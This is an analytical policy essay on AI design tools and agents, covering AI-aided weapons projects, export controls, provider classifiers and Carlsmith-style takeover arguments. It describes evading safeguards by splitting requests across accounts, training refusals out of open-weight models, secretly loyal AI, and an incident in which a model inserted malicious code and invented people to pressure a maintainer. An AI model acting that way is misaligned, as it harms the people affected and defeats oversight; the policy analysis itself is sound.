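The weapons projects used AI design aids ranging from a program that only generates molecules to several coding agents working at once. The table gives an estimate of what would have changed if the AI could only have returned answers and people had run every program and test themselves. Nobody has repeated the projects under that condition.

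| Case | What the AI did | If it could only return answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-molecule search | Specialised program generated and scored molecules | No change; it already only returned a list |
| Anti-torpedo system | Wrote and criticised documents, wrote some software | Little change |
| Software against air defences | Wrote and revised modules through chat and coding tools | Slower, probably still feasible |
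| Yemen rockets and missiles | Several coding agents wrote, researched and reviewed | Much slower, and the group would have needed more programmers |
| Russian drone swarm | Coding agent wrote and tested code in the team's own files | Slower, with more work for the team |

A chatbot can write the same code as a coding agent, but somebody has to copy it into the project, run it, and describe any errors to the chatbot, which takes time and some skill. By Amdahl's law, this manual work limits the speed of the whole project. The Yemen group avoided that limit by managing a team of agents. Taking away the agents would therefore have hurt groups short of engineers the most. It would only have inconvenienced the Chinese defence researcher, who had institutional support.

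Removing access to the outside world would have done even less. In Anthropic's drone tests, the models had no internet access and could affect things outside the sandbox only by returning a program. This confined system met the definition of a design tool, as the stent designer did, yet it produced software that steered a simulated drone to its target. A sandbox cannot control how a person later uses that software.

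Ensuring that the models had no goals of their own would not have helped either. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had its own goal of building a rocket, and the trouble with MegaSyn was that it optimised exactly what its users asked for. People controlled every project. Requiring a person to approve each step guards against a system that acts on the wrong goal, but here the person had the harmful goal and would have approved.

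Misuse can even be harder to prevent when a tool is narrow. Claude refused many of the Yemen group's requests because a general model can sometimes recognize what a piece of engineering is for. MegaSyn had no information about people or weapons, so it could not do this, and it worked the same way whether toxicity was penalized or rewarded. The bracket software can't recognize its purpose either, so any check on its use has to come from elsewhere, such as its sellers or export rules. Restricting a design tool to physics, as in the STEM AI proposal, would remove the risk that it manipulates its reviewers, but it would also leave the tool unable to notice what they are doing.

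Agency matters in a different way in the Russian project, whose most dangerous feature was that the finished drones would choose and attack targets on their own. A tool with no autonomy could have produced the same design. An engineer could run the tool offline, read every line of its output, and still end up with a weapon that selects people to kill without human approval.

Keeping AI systems away from laboratories and factories would do more good than taking away their planning ability. So far, anyone who wants a chemical weapon has had to obtain materials and do the work, or find people who will. Each step is difficult and gives others a chance to notice. OPCW's advisers describe AI systems that can already coordinate several stages of design and testing over long periods, and automated laboratories that could put the results into practice for users with little hands-on experience. If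 someone connected the two without checking users or requests, it would greatly lower these barriers, which made the 40,000 molecules mostly a warning.

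## Rules and safeguards on what may be designed

Governments controlled some kinds of design software long before AI agents were a concern, because of what people could build with the results. Many countries, for example, require a licence to export a program that calculates how hot a missile's nose gets during re-entry, even though the program has no goals and only returns numbers. Export controls are a long-standing legal response to passive tools with dangerous outputs, so they are a good guide to what law can do about AI systems that design things.

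### Missile software and missile drawings

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 countries keep a common list of missile-related items and apply it through their own export laws. The list centres on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The March 2024 edition also covers software "specially designed" for modelling or simulating these systems and their main parts, including software that calculates airflow and heat (MTCR, 2024). Software for designing satellite launchers falls under the same entry as software for ballistic missiles, because the entry applies whatever the rocket's purpose.

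Under the regime's definition, an item is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The definition therefore does not cover the bracket software, even when an engineer uses it on a missile part, or a general language model such as GPT-6 Astra. Other entries on the list use broader phrases. "Designed or modified" covers things adapted for one purpose that also serve others, such as a titanium-coated pump made for a missile that could also move corrosive liquids. "Usable in" covers anything suitable, whether or not its makers had missiles in mind. The narrow phrase is understandable for software, because "usable in" would have covered a large part of the world's engineering software. But the narrow phrase works best when people write a separate program for each kind of calculation, and one general model can now do the work of many such programs.

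A 2009 version of the European Union's *List of Defence-Related Products* has a similar entry for software specially designed to model or evaluate weapon systems. Its entry for software that determines the effects of weapons is broader because it omits the words "specially designed".

The missile regime also controls what a design tool produces. Its list covers "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, which can include blueprints, formulae, algorithms and engineering designs. A detailed design for a large rocket stage could therefore be on the list even if it came from a general AI system that is not itself listed. Guidance software from such a system could be listed too, if it was written or modified to run a guidance system accurate to within 3.33% of the missile's range (10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres).

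However, the list exempts software and information "in the public domain", meaning anything its owner has released without restrictions on sharing it further. An open-weight model that anyone may copy would probably qualify, even if its developers had trained it only on missile data. Export controls also apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, so they don't cover a group that designs a missile in its own country with a model it has already downloaded.

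### Who needs a licence under US rules

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and harmful or military uses. ESD Alliance (2026), the trade association of companies that make chip-design software, held a briefing on these rules in June 2026. According to its lawyers, an exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who the buyer is, or what the buyer will do with it. Sending a file abroad is an export, and so is letting someone abroad open it on a shared drive. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a US office counts as an export to that colleague's country.

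Rules on buyers can restrict the sale of design software even when the software itself is on no list. Lambda Research, a US company, sells programs for designing lenses and lighting. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes how the company supplied Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and the Chinese company SiCarrier while both were on the US list of restricted parties. In October 2026 Lambda settled 66 alleged violations for US$2 million. BIS objected to the automatic updates as well as the original sales, and treated the USB keys that unlock the software as exports too. A government can therefore restrict an ordinary design tool without having to show that the tool is dangerous. But it has to know which buyers to worry about, and nobody would have listed the Russian drone team before it started work.

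Online services fit these rules less well. ESD Alliance's lawyers say that letting a customer use software over the internet does not inherently involve an export, because the program stays on the company's computers. However, downloading the program can require a licence, and so can technology that the customer creates with it. Even if the service itself is legal, a chatbot that gives a user abroad a controlled missile design might therefore be making an illegal export, and in practice the company would have to notice that this had happened.

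### The case of gate-all-around chips

Chip-design software shows how governments apply these rules to a tool with great civilian value. Chips are made of transistors, switches in which a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In the newest type, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces the current that leaks when the switch is off. According to BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), this gate-all-around design is key to chips of the 3-nanometre generation and beyond, can run up to 50% faster than the conventional type, and has uses that include communications satellites and defence.

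Nobody can lay out billions of such transistors by hand. Engineers describe how signals should move through the chip, and software turns that description into drawings of the layers that a factory will print. The software chooses where each component goes, routes the wires, distributes the clock signal and reduces the power the chip draws. Like the bracket software, it runs a design loop, scoring designs by their estimated speed and power.

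In December 2021 the 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control software specially designed for developing gate-all-around chips. The US version took effect in October 2022. It applies to programs that take a chip design all the way from signal description to factory drawings, or that optimise power or timing.

BIS admitted in the rule that this boundary is hard to find. Companies sell design software in modules divided by function rather than by type of chip, and the details are often trade secrets. In effect, the bureau had required export licences for a tool before it could fully say how to recognise one. It therefore delayed the control by 60 days and asked the public which features, such as an especially efficient wire router, make a program particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits.

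Partly for this reason, the United States also controls what buyers do with the software. A seller needs a licence for any chip-design program subject to US rules if it knows that someone will use the program to design an advanced chip for production in China. This rule doesn't require anyone to classify the program, but it depends on what the seller knows.

### Six weeks without updates

In late May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters to the three main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, that required a licence to sell a broad category of chip-design software to anyone in China. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that the bureau normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular companies. This time it treated all of China as a place where the software might reach the military.

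The letters barred updates, patches and support, but did not stop anyone from running a copy already installed in China. Synopsys's head of investor relations told DIGITIMES that customers typically had contracts of two and a half to three and a half years and could carry on for now, but that "they'll go dark at some point". A Chinese chip designer would therefore have had months or years to look for another supplier, while its software fell behind the factories' newest processes.

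The restrictions ended before this could matter. Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had withdrawn its letter on 2 July, and Hemmelgarn (2025), in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, said the next day that Siemens had resumed sales and support. Jacobs reports in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* that the reversal followed a wider deal involving rare earths, the metals that China supplies for magnets and electronics. In its letters, BIS had given the risk of military use as the reason for the restrictions, and a deal about metals did nothing to reduce that risk. The restrictions therefore seem to have been at least partly a bargaining counter, which is a weak basis for a safety measure.

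The older system remains. ESD Alliance's June 2026 briefing still listed the gate-all-around control, the rule on advanced chips made in China and the restrictions on particular buyers. Newer entries cover software for packaging several chips together and for some methods of printing chips.

In November 2026, the government tightened an existing control applied at the factory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories must presume an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer qualifies or the factory can overcome the presumption. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), designers have fewer ways to show otherwise if they or their parent companies are based in certain countries. The factory may be a more reliable place to intervene, since a finished chip design is useless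 without one of the few factories able to make it, whereas many workshops can machine a bracket.

### Better chips, stronger AI

Unlike a better bracket, a better chip can be used to train a stronger AI model, which can then help design the next chip. This gives governments that worry about AI a reason to control chip design that is separate from the chips' use in weapons. How urgent this is depends on how much of the design work AI now does.

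The clearest published example from 2025 is a modest one from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chips. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the chip designers checked the change and accepted it for a coming chip, and that a standard tool later in the process had independently found the same saving. The system also made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. This is a real case of an AI system speeding up the training of AI, but the gain was small and came from software.

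By 2026 the suppliers of chip-design tools had moved from optimisers to agents. Synopsys (2026) announced in July that it and the chipmaker Nvidia had developed "fully autonomous, long-running" agents for designing chips and electronic systems. This is a vendor's description at a trade conference, and the announcement includes no data on how much engineering time the agents save or how good their chips are. It does show that chip design is moving from tools to agents, as Gwern predicted for tools in general, and that the companies that sell the tools are leading the change.

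The old export controls still have some use when agents do the designing. An agent that designs a chip needs a program to evaluate its designs, and the best ones are commercial programs that estimate timing and power using data from the factory. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra could not have improved the stent without the Abaqus simulations. A country that cannot buy the programs could have agents write replacements, though, and if coding agents become good enough at this, the software will be much less of a chokepoint than the factories.

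### What a provider can do

Export law mostly deals with copies of a model that leave the company. When the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can also control how people use it from day to day.

The first safeguard is the provider's usage rules, which list what customers may not ask for. These rules can be stricter than the law and can apply to governments. Military Times reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A provider that limits military design work may therefore lose some of its largest customers to competitors with looser rules.

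Usage rules do not stop anyone who is prepared to break them, so providers add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The researchers wrote down in plain language what to allow and what to forbid, had a language model generate many examples of both, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In a test with 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, mostly about chemical and biological weapons, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

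After finding the weapons projects of 2026, Anthropic added classifiers for requests to develop conventional weapons. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has both civilian and military uses. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but thousands of engineers ask how to keep a vehicle on course when its satellite signal fails. The code that steers a drone toward a moving truck is much like the code that lands a delivery drone on one, and a user can ask for it without saying what the drone will carry or why.

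Classifiers can also block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one engineering request in 10,000 is for a weapon, and a classifier blocks 95% of these and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The provider can make the classifier more lenient, but it will then miss more requests for weapons.

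Providers can reduce both kinds of error by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose a weapons project and an ordinary project each take 20 requests, and each request has a 10% chance of being flagged in the weapons project and a 1% chance in the ordinary one. If the flags are independent and one flag triggers a human review, the provider reviews 88% of the weapons projects, but also 18% of the ordinary ones. If it waits for three flags, it reviews 32% of the weapons projects and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Which rule is better depends on how many reviewers the provider can afford and how much harm one missed project could do.

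Reviewers who find a weapons project can ban the account and tell others. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing matters because a banned user can move to a competitor. He can also use somebody else's account. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases from 2026, an attacker worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim.

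### Where the safeguards stop

Some requests are harmless one by one but can add up to a weapon. A user can ask for a filter that estimates position from noisy sensors, then for a controller that keeps a body stable in wind, then for a program that connects the two, without ever mentioning a weapon. LawZero's guardrail has the same weakness when questions about a pump, a valve and a reaction are answered separately. Reviewing whole accounts helps, but a careful user can spread the work over several accounts or providers and do the incriminating part himself.

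Safeguards applied by a provider do not reach offline tools. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its search for toxic molecules on an old Mac, and the simulation toolkit that the Yemen group had built kept working after Anthropic banned the group. Chinese chip designers in 2025 could also have kept using their software, but only until their licences ran out. Sellers keep some control over software that needs a key or subscription, but nobody has that control over software that users wrote themselves.

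Open-weight models have broad abilities and, like offline tools, can be used without supervision. A developer can train such a model to refuse weapons requests, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, and no provider sees the requests. The remaining protection is that these models are weaker. In its September 2026 tests of intelligence and weapons tasks, Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight models it tried typically performed between its Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos models.

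The gap between closed and open-weight models varies with the task. In the drone tests, it was much smaller for dropping payloads than for reaching vehicles. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually and warns that it "should not be mistaken for safety". The company also calls for research on making open-weight models safer. Classifiers on closed models therefore only delay a determined user until an open-weight model can do the same work. The delay still gives defenders time to prepare, and many users will not take the trouble to run a large model themselves.

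US export rules do little about this. In January 2025 the government created a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced AI models as part of the wider AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that control. It instead requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The rule might slow the training of the next open-weight model, but it has no effect on those people have already downloaded.

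### Whether AI law covers design tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest AI law so far, but it hardly applies to design tools. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some programs that use machine learning only to speed up established methods of optimisation or physical simulation. A surrogate model of air flow may therefore not count as an AI system.

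Even if it does count, the Act's strict rules apply mainly to listed uses, such as hiring, policing and the safety parts of regulated products. AI control software inside a lift might be such a part, but a program that only helped an engineer design the lift's brackets would not be. The finished lift would still have to meet ordinary safety law.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These rules cover leading language models but not a protein-structure predictor or a program like MegaSyn, however dangerous its output. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. It names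 four risks to examine in every case, none of which covers guidance software for an ordinary missile: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Act also excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states, not the EU, are responsible for their own national security. A missile maker's in-house design system is therefore exempt, but the Act still covers a chatbot used by engineers of every kind. Oddly, this means the Act leaves out the design tools whose makers openly intend them for weapons.

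The US government has relied more on cooperation. Military Times reports that, under an executive order, companies can volunteer to have the Defense Department scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said firms had agreed that the government could spend 30 days examining models with "weaponization capability". He was talking mainly about hacking, and the arrangement does not cover design software.

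Some of these rules do cover agency, but only for large general models. The Commission can consider autonomy and access to tools, among other criteria, when deciding whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical or nuclear weapon, which a passive model could give. It also includes serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

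| Rule | What it depends on | Would giving the system a browser or a laboratory change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile regime's entry for design software | Whether the software has any use besides missiles | No |
| US control on gate-all-around software | The type of chip and what the software does | No |
| US data-centre rule of 2026 | Computing power supplied, and where the customer is based | No |
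| EU rules on general-purpose models | Range of tasks, and mainly computing power used in training | Possibly, for a model below the threshold |
| California's frontier-model law | Computing power used in training, and the kind of harm | Yes, by adding harms the model could cause on its own |

None of these rules treats a system more leniently because it only returns designs, although some researchers have proposed laws that would. The export controls also do not become stricter when an agent starts operating a tool. A permitted customer could connect a chip-design program to one of the new autonomous agents without another export licence for the program, as long as the buyer, the location and the intended chip stayed the same.

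## What design tools change in the argument for AI takeover

The law could reasonably treat design tools more leniently than agents if the tools made a takeover less likely. Joe Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument is the easiest to use for checking whether they do, because he split it into steps and gave each a probability.

### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He concentrates on systems with three properties:

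- Advanced capability means beating the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model covers what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if humans tried to switch it off about as well as a person could.

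AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, just as the bracket software's covers only a block of metal.

A system that can only answer questions belongs in Carlsmith's category if it chooses its answers to promote its objectives, because the category does not require access to the outside world. Putting a system in a sandbox therefore does not take it out of the category. A system falls outside the category if it has no goals of its own or knows nothing outside a narrow field.

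The table gives his premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than US$1 trillion of damage | 65% |
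| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability that safe systems would be difficult to build, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems. He also expected smaller incidents to give warning before one that caused a trillion dollars in damage. That amount is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and such a loss would be far less severe than losing control of the world.

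The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the separate figures. He did not treat any of these numbers as firm. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Some readers thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that it means being about 95% sure that no such catastrophe will happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected to how Carlsmith divided up the problem. A list of steps toward catastrophe makes each step look like another chance to escape, but reaching lasting safety may also take several steps. If it took four, each with an 80% chance, the chance of completing them all would be only 41%. Carlsmith accepted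 that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false.

Events have also made Carlsmith's first two premises more likely. Companies now sell agents and rely on them in their own research, so a 35% chance that capable planning systems will still be infeasible in 2070 is hard to justify, as is a 20% chance that nobody will have much reason to build them. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping his other figures gives 9.9%, close to his revised estimate.

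### If tools met the demand

Carlsmith's doubts about the incentive premise were mostly that collections of specialised tools might do most of the valuable work without forming a strategically aware planner. He wrote that it would be a substantial source of comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

Suppose this happens to a large extent. The other five probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so the result is 6.4% times the probability of strong incentives. Of the figures below, only the 80% and the 5.1% come from Carlsmith, and the rest are illustrative.

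| Probability of strong incentives | Carlsmith's product | Product if some people build agents anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

Halving the probability of strong incentives halves the product, which reaches zero only when that probability does. Even then, the actual risk would be above zero, because somebody might build a dangerous planner without a strong incentive. Carlsmith mentions scientific curiosity as a possible motive. AISafety.info, an introductory website, suggests that some people will want to create a new species, or will build agents for no particular reason. The last column assumes a 2% chance of catastrophe if such systems are feasible but incentives are weak, so the risk never falls below 1.3%, however good the tools are. It would approach zero only if almost nobody built agents for any reason.

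Tools could also do most of the work without making the incentive premise much less likely. The premise depends on whether there are strong incentives to build agents, not on how much of the work agents do. If tools did nine tenths of the world's engineering and research, the remaining tenth could still make agents very profitable.

Carlsmith also defines incentives broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest ones are flammable, that counts as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer safer ones. Similarly, the researchers in the stent study wanted a better stent, and they used a general language model that had learned far more than stent design. When companies use such models to meet the demand for designs, they add to the incentive to build general models. Only tools built in other ways, such as topology optimisers and protein-structure predictors, reduce that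 incentive.

Confining a general model to a sandbox can still reduce the risk by making it harder for a system with bad goals to do damage, which lowers the probabilities of the later premises. If confinement were common enough to lower the chance of trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 50%, and the chance that this damage grows into a loss of power from 40% to 30%, the product of all the premises would be 3.0%, with the incentive premise still at 80%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that separation can help even if companies build many general models.

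An incident in July 2026 shows what confinement prevents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. GPT-6 Astra was also persistent in the stent study, but it was confined to a sandbox and could only produce more stent designs.

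### Designs for a later agent to use

Tools could also make a later agent more dangerous. If excellent planning and forecasting tools already exist, an agent with poor judgement can consult them. People call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers accumulate before anyone has software that can exploit them. Older accounts of AI risk assumed that the first agents would be poor planners, so people would see them fail before they became dangerous. People might not get that warning if the first agents can use such tools.

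When a planning tool improves from somewhat below human level to human level, people gain little because they can already plan that well, but a weak agent gains a great deal. Making tools more reliable could therefore help a future agent more than it helps the people overseeing the agent. One possible conclusion is that developers should build agents early and planning tools late, so that the first agents have few good planning tools to use.

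This would be a bad trade, because it would bring forward the more dangerous kind of system. The argument is also somewhat out of date. The leading planning tools and agents are now the same language models, so there was no long period in which tools improved and agents did not. The overhang is more plausible for specialised programs that predict how proteins fold or how air flows, and for the designs they produce.

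Stored designs are useful to an agent because they save time. Suppose an agent needs ten machines and must finish each one before starting the next. If each takes 30 days to design and 10 to build, the project takes 400 days. With tested designs on file, it takes 100, so people have a quarter of the time to notice and intervene. Manufacturing still limits the agent, perhaps severely if it has no factory.

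### Faster AI research

Tools that design better chips or training methods could speed up the development of dangerous agents without being agents themselves. The gains from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve were small, but small gains add up, and a general improvement in efficiency helps everyone who trains AI models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. At threefold a year, a result that takes 10^24 calculations now would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. By the paper's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025, would need two years for the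 larger amount and about nine days for the smaller. A design tool that doubled the speed of the chips would halve both times.

If design tools bring capable planning systems sooner, Carlsmith's overall risk estimate hardly changes, because his deadline is 2070 and he already thought such systems would probably arrive by then. The effect is larger on his premise about how hard it is to build safe systems, since researchers would have less time to learn how to build them. Narrow tools may not make up for the lost time, since a system like Hubinger's STEM AI could speed up chip design but not research on controlling AI.

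### People who take power with AI

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which AI systems give power to the wrong people. This kind of takeover does not require a system with its own goal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that developers could build AI systems secretly loyal to one person or faction. These systems would appear to put the law and the public good first while advancing their owners' interests. A few compromised systems could be enough, because a whole AI workforce could descend from them.

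*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could begin inside a company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system, and without oversight they gradually start using it to gain power. Earlier coups needed many conspirators, any of whom could give the plot away. If each conspirator has a 1% chance of revealing the plot, a group of 20 has an 82% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

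Soldiers and police officers are also a check on power because they can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments must avoid antagonising the people who protect them, and that AI could weaken this check by automating surveillance and military units. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), conspirators could seize control of an automated army through political subversion, hacking, backdoors or instructions planted by insiders.

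A secretly loyal workforce and an automated army both consist of AI agents, even though people choose the agents' goals. A program that only returns designs cannot replace those agents, but it could help people build them, much as a coding agent helped the Russian drone team.

A group with only design tools would face the same material limits as the weapons projects. Seizing power would therefore be harder for it than for a group that also had AI agents to do the work. These limits constrain states with arms industries least, so design tools are most dangerous where power is already concentrated.

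A person with a very capable tool arguably has all the properties in Carlsmith's argument, because the person supplies the planning and strategic awareness. The result could be the same for the victims. But a group of people can direct only so much work at once, and its members have to communicate with one another, which gives the police something to look for. However, the group would need only the advanced capability from AI, which might arrive before dangerous agents do.

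### Catastrophes without an agent or a plot

Some disasters can happen without an autonomous agent or anyone plotting to take power. In Wentworth's story, the inventor of the garage fusion generator meant well and wanted no power over anyone. Carlsmith thinks this kind of harm is usually easier to contain than harm from an agent that seeks power. His example is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stop people cleaning it up. Pathogens and computer viruses are harder to contain because they copy themselves, though they do not plan.

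Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say increasingly capable tools could lead to wars, economic collapse, engineered pathogens and police states, but think humanity could probably survive these. They consider AI systems that stop being passive tools and permanently disempower people to be the greater danger, because nobody could undo the result. This is a reasonable ranking of extinction risks, but the lesser disasters would still be terrible for the people living through them. A police state that used AI to prevent every revolt might also be impossible to undo.

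### Better defences and inspections

The same tools can also make people safer. Engineers can use them to find faults in a water utility's control software or to verify the software that replaces it. Carlsmith expects AI systems outside his dangerous category to have a large effect on the world and perhaps to help manage the risk from those inside it.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always cost much less to use than to stop. They also point out that attackers may have a head start even where defence eventually wins. If an AI system finds a flaw in a utility's software in a day and the utility takes three months to install the repair, attackers have nearly three months to exploit the flaw. A design tool can speed up writing the repair, but not necessarily installing it.

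Design tools could also help governments check whether others are secretly training dangerous models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use and resist tampering by a state. They think adding such mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years, provided that inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors would need physical access. Chip-design software could speed up this work, which would make it harder to build a dangerous agent in secret, but the same software is also used to design faster chips for training.

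### Proposals to build tools instead of agents

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to deliberately choose AI tools over AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all tasks better than people. At a conference in Lisbon, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that a race between the United States and China to build AGI would be a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one builds it before anybody knows how to control it.

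He would allow every AI tool that meets national safety standards, the way governments approve drugs and aircraft. Developers would not be allowed to release AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. The rules would cover development as well as release, because he puts AGI in the same category as laboratory work that could start a pandemic. He expects each country to adopt such rules out of self-interest. The United States and China could then coordinate their standards and press other countries to do the same.

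Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. This includes self-driving cars and today's military AI, so it is much broader than a program that returns designs for someone else to use. Tool AI is controllable by definition, which leaves regulators to find out which systems qualify. His comparison with aircraft is of limited help here because engineers can measure how often a jet engine fails from many hours of flight data, but nobody has comparable data on a system that might behave differently once it is powerful enough to resist.

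The definition also depends on who "we" are. A dictator can have perfect control over a surveillance system that serves specific goals. Tegmark's safety standards could exclude such a system, but a government that wants one would be writing the standards.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws a more precise line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system may be very strong in one or two of these and still be a tool, as long as people's control over it matches its ability. He proposes that developers who combine all three be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Those who build more limited systems would get "safe harbors" from this liability. He also proposes hard limits on the computation used for training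 and running models, so that a system cannot become too powerful or too fast.

Unlike any current law on design software, Aguirre's liability rule would make a company's costs depend partly on whether it built a tool or an agent, which would help weaken the incentive premise. The rule would be hard to apply, though, because autonomy depends on the scaffold as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra worked on the stent for 35 hours without supervision, but only inside a sandbox. A court would have to decide whether this counts as high autonomy, and whether the developer is liable if a customer later gives the model a browser.

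The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and its draft treaty (Scher et al.) would stop countries from building it. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Existing models could keep running, but with no more than 10^23 calculations of further training.

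Under the treaty, research on specific applications "is permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general abilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples. The body that runs the treaty could also approve larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A surrogate model trained on 400 simulations to predict the drag of cars would almost certainly fall far below the threshold for monitoring.

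However, the draft restricts one kind of engineering design. Research on faster or more efficient AI chips, and on better ways of making them, would be monitored or banned. Such chips would help people reach dangerous AI abilities with a smaller data centre, which is easier to hide.

The table applies the definitions in each proposal to some of the systems described earlier. None of the three proposals discusses these particular systems.

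| System | Tegmark | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that searches for drug molecules | Yes, if it meets safety standards | Yes, with oversight that fits the risk | Yes, and encouraged |
| Research tool for designing faster AI chips | Yes, if it meets safety standards | Yes | Only with monitoring, or not at all |
| New, stronger coding agent with internet access | Only if the developer can show that people control it | Strict liability if it is high on all three properties, within the limits on computation | No, if training exceeds the limit |
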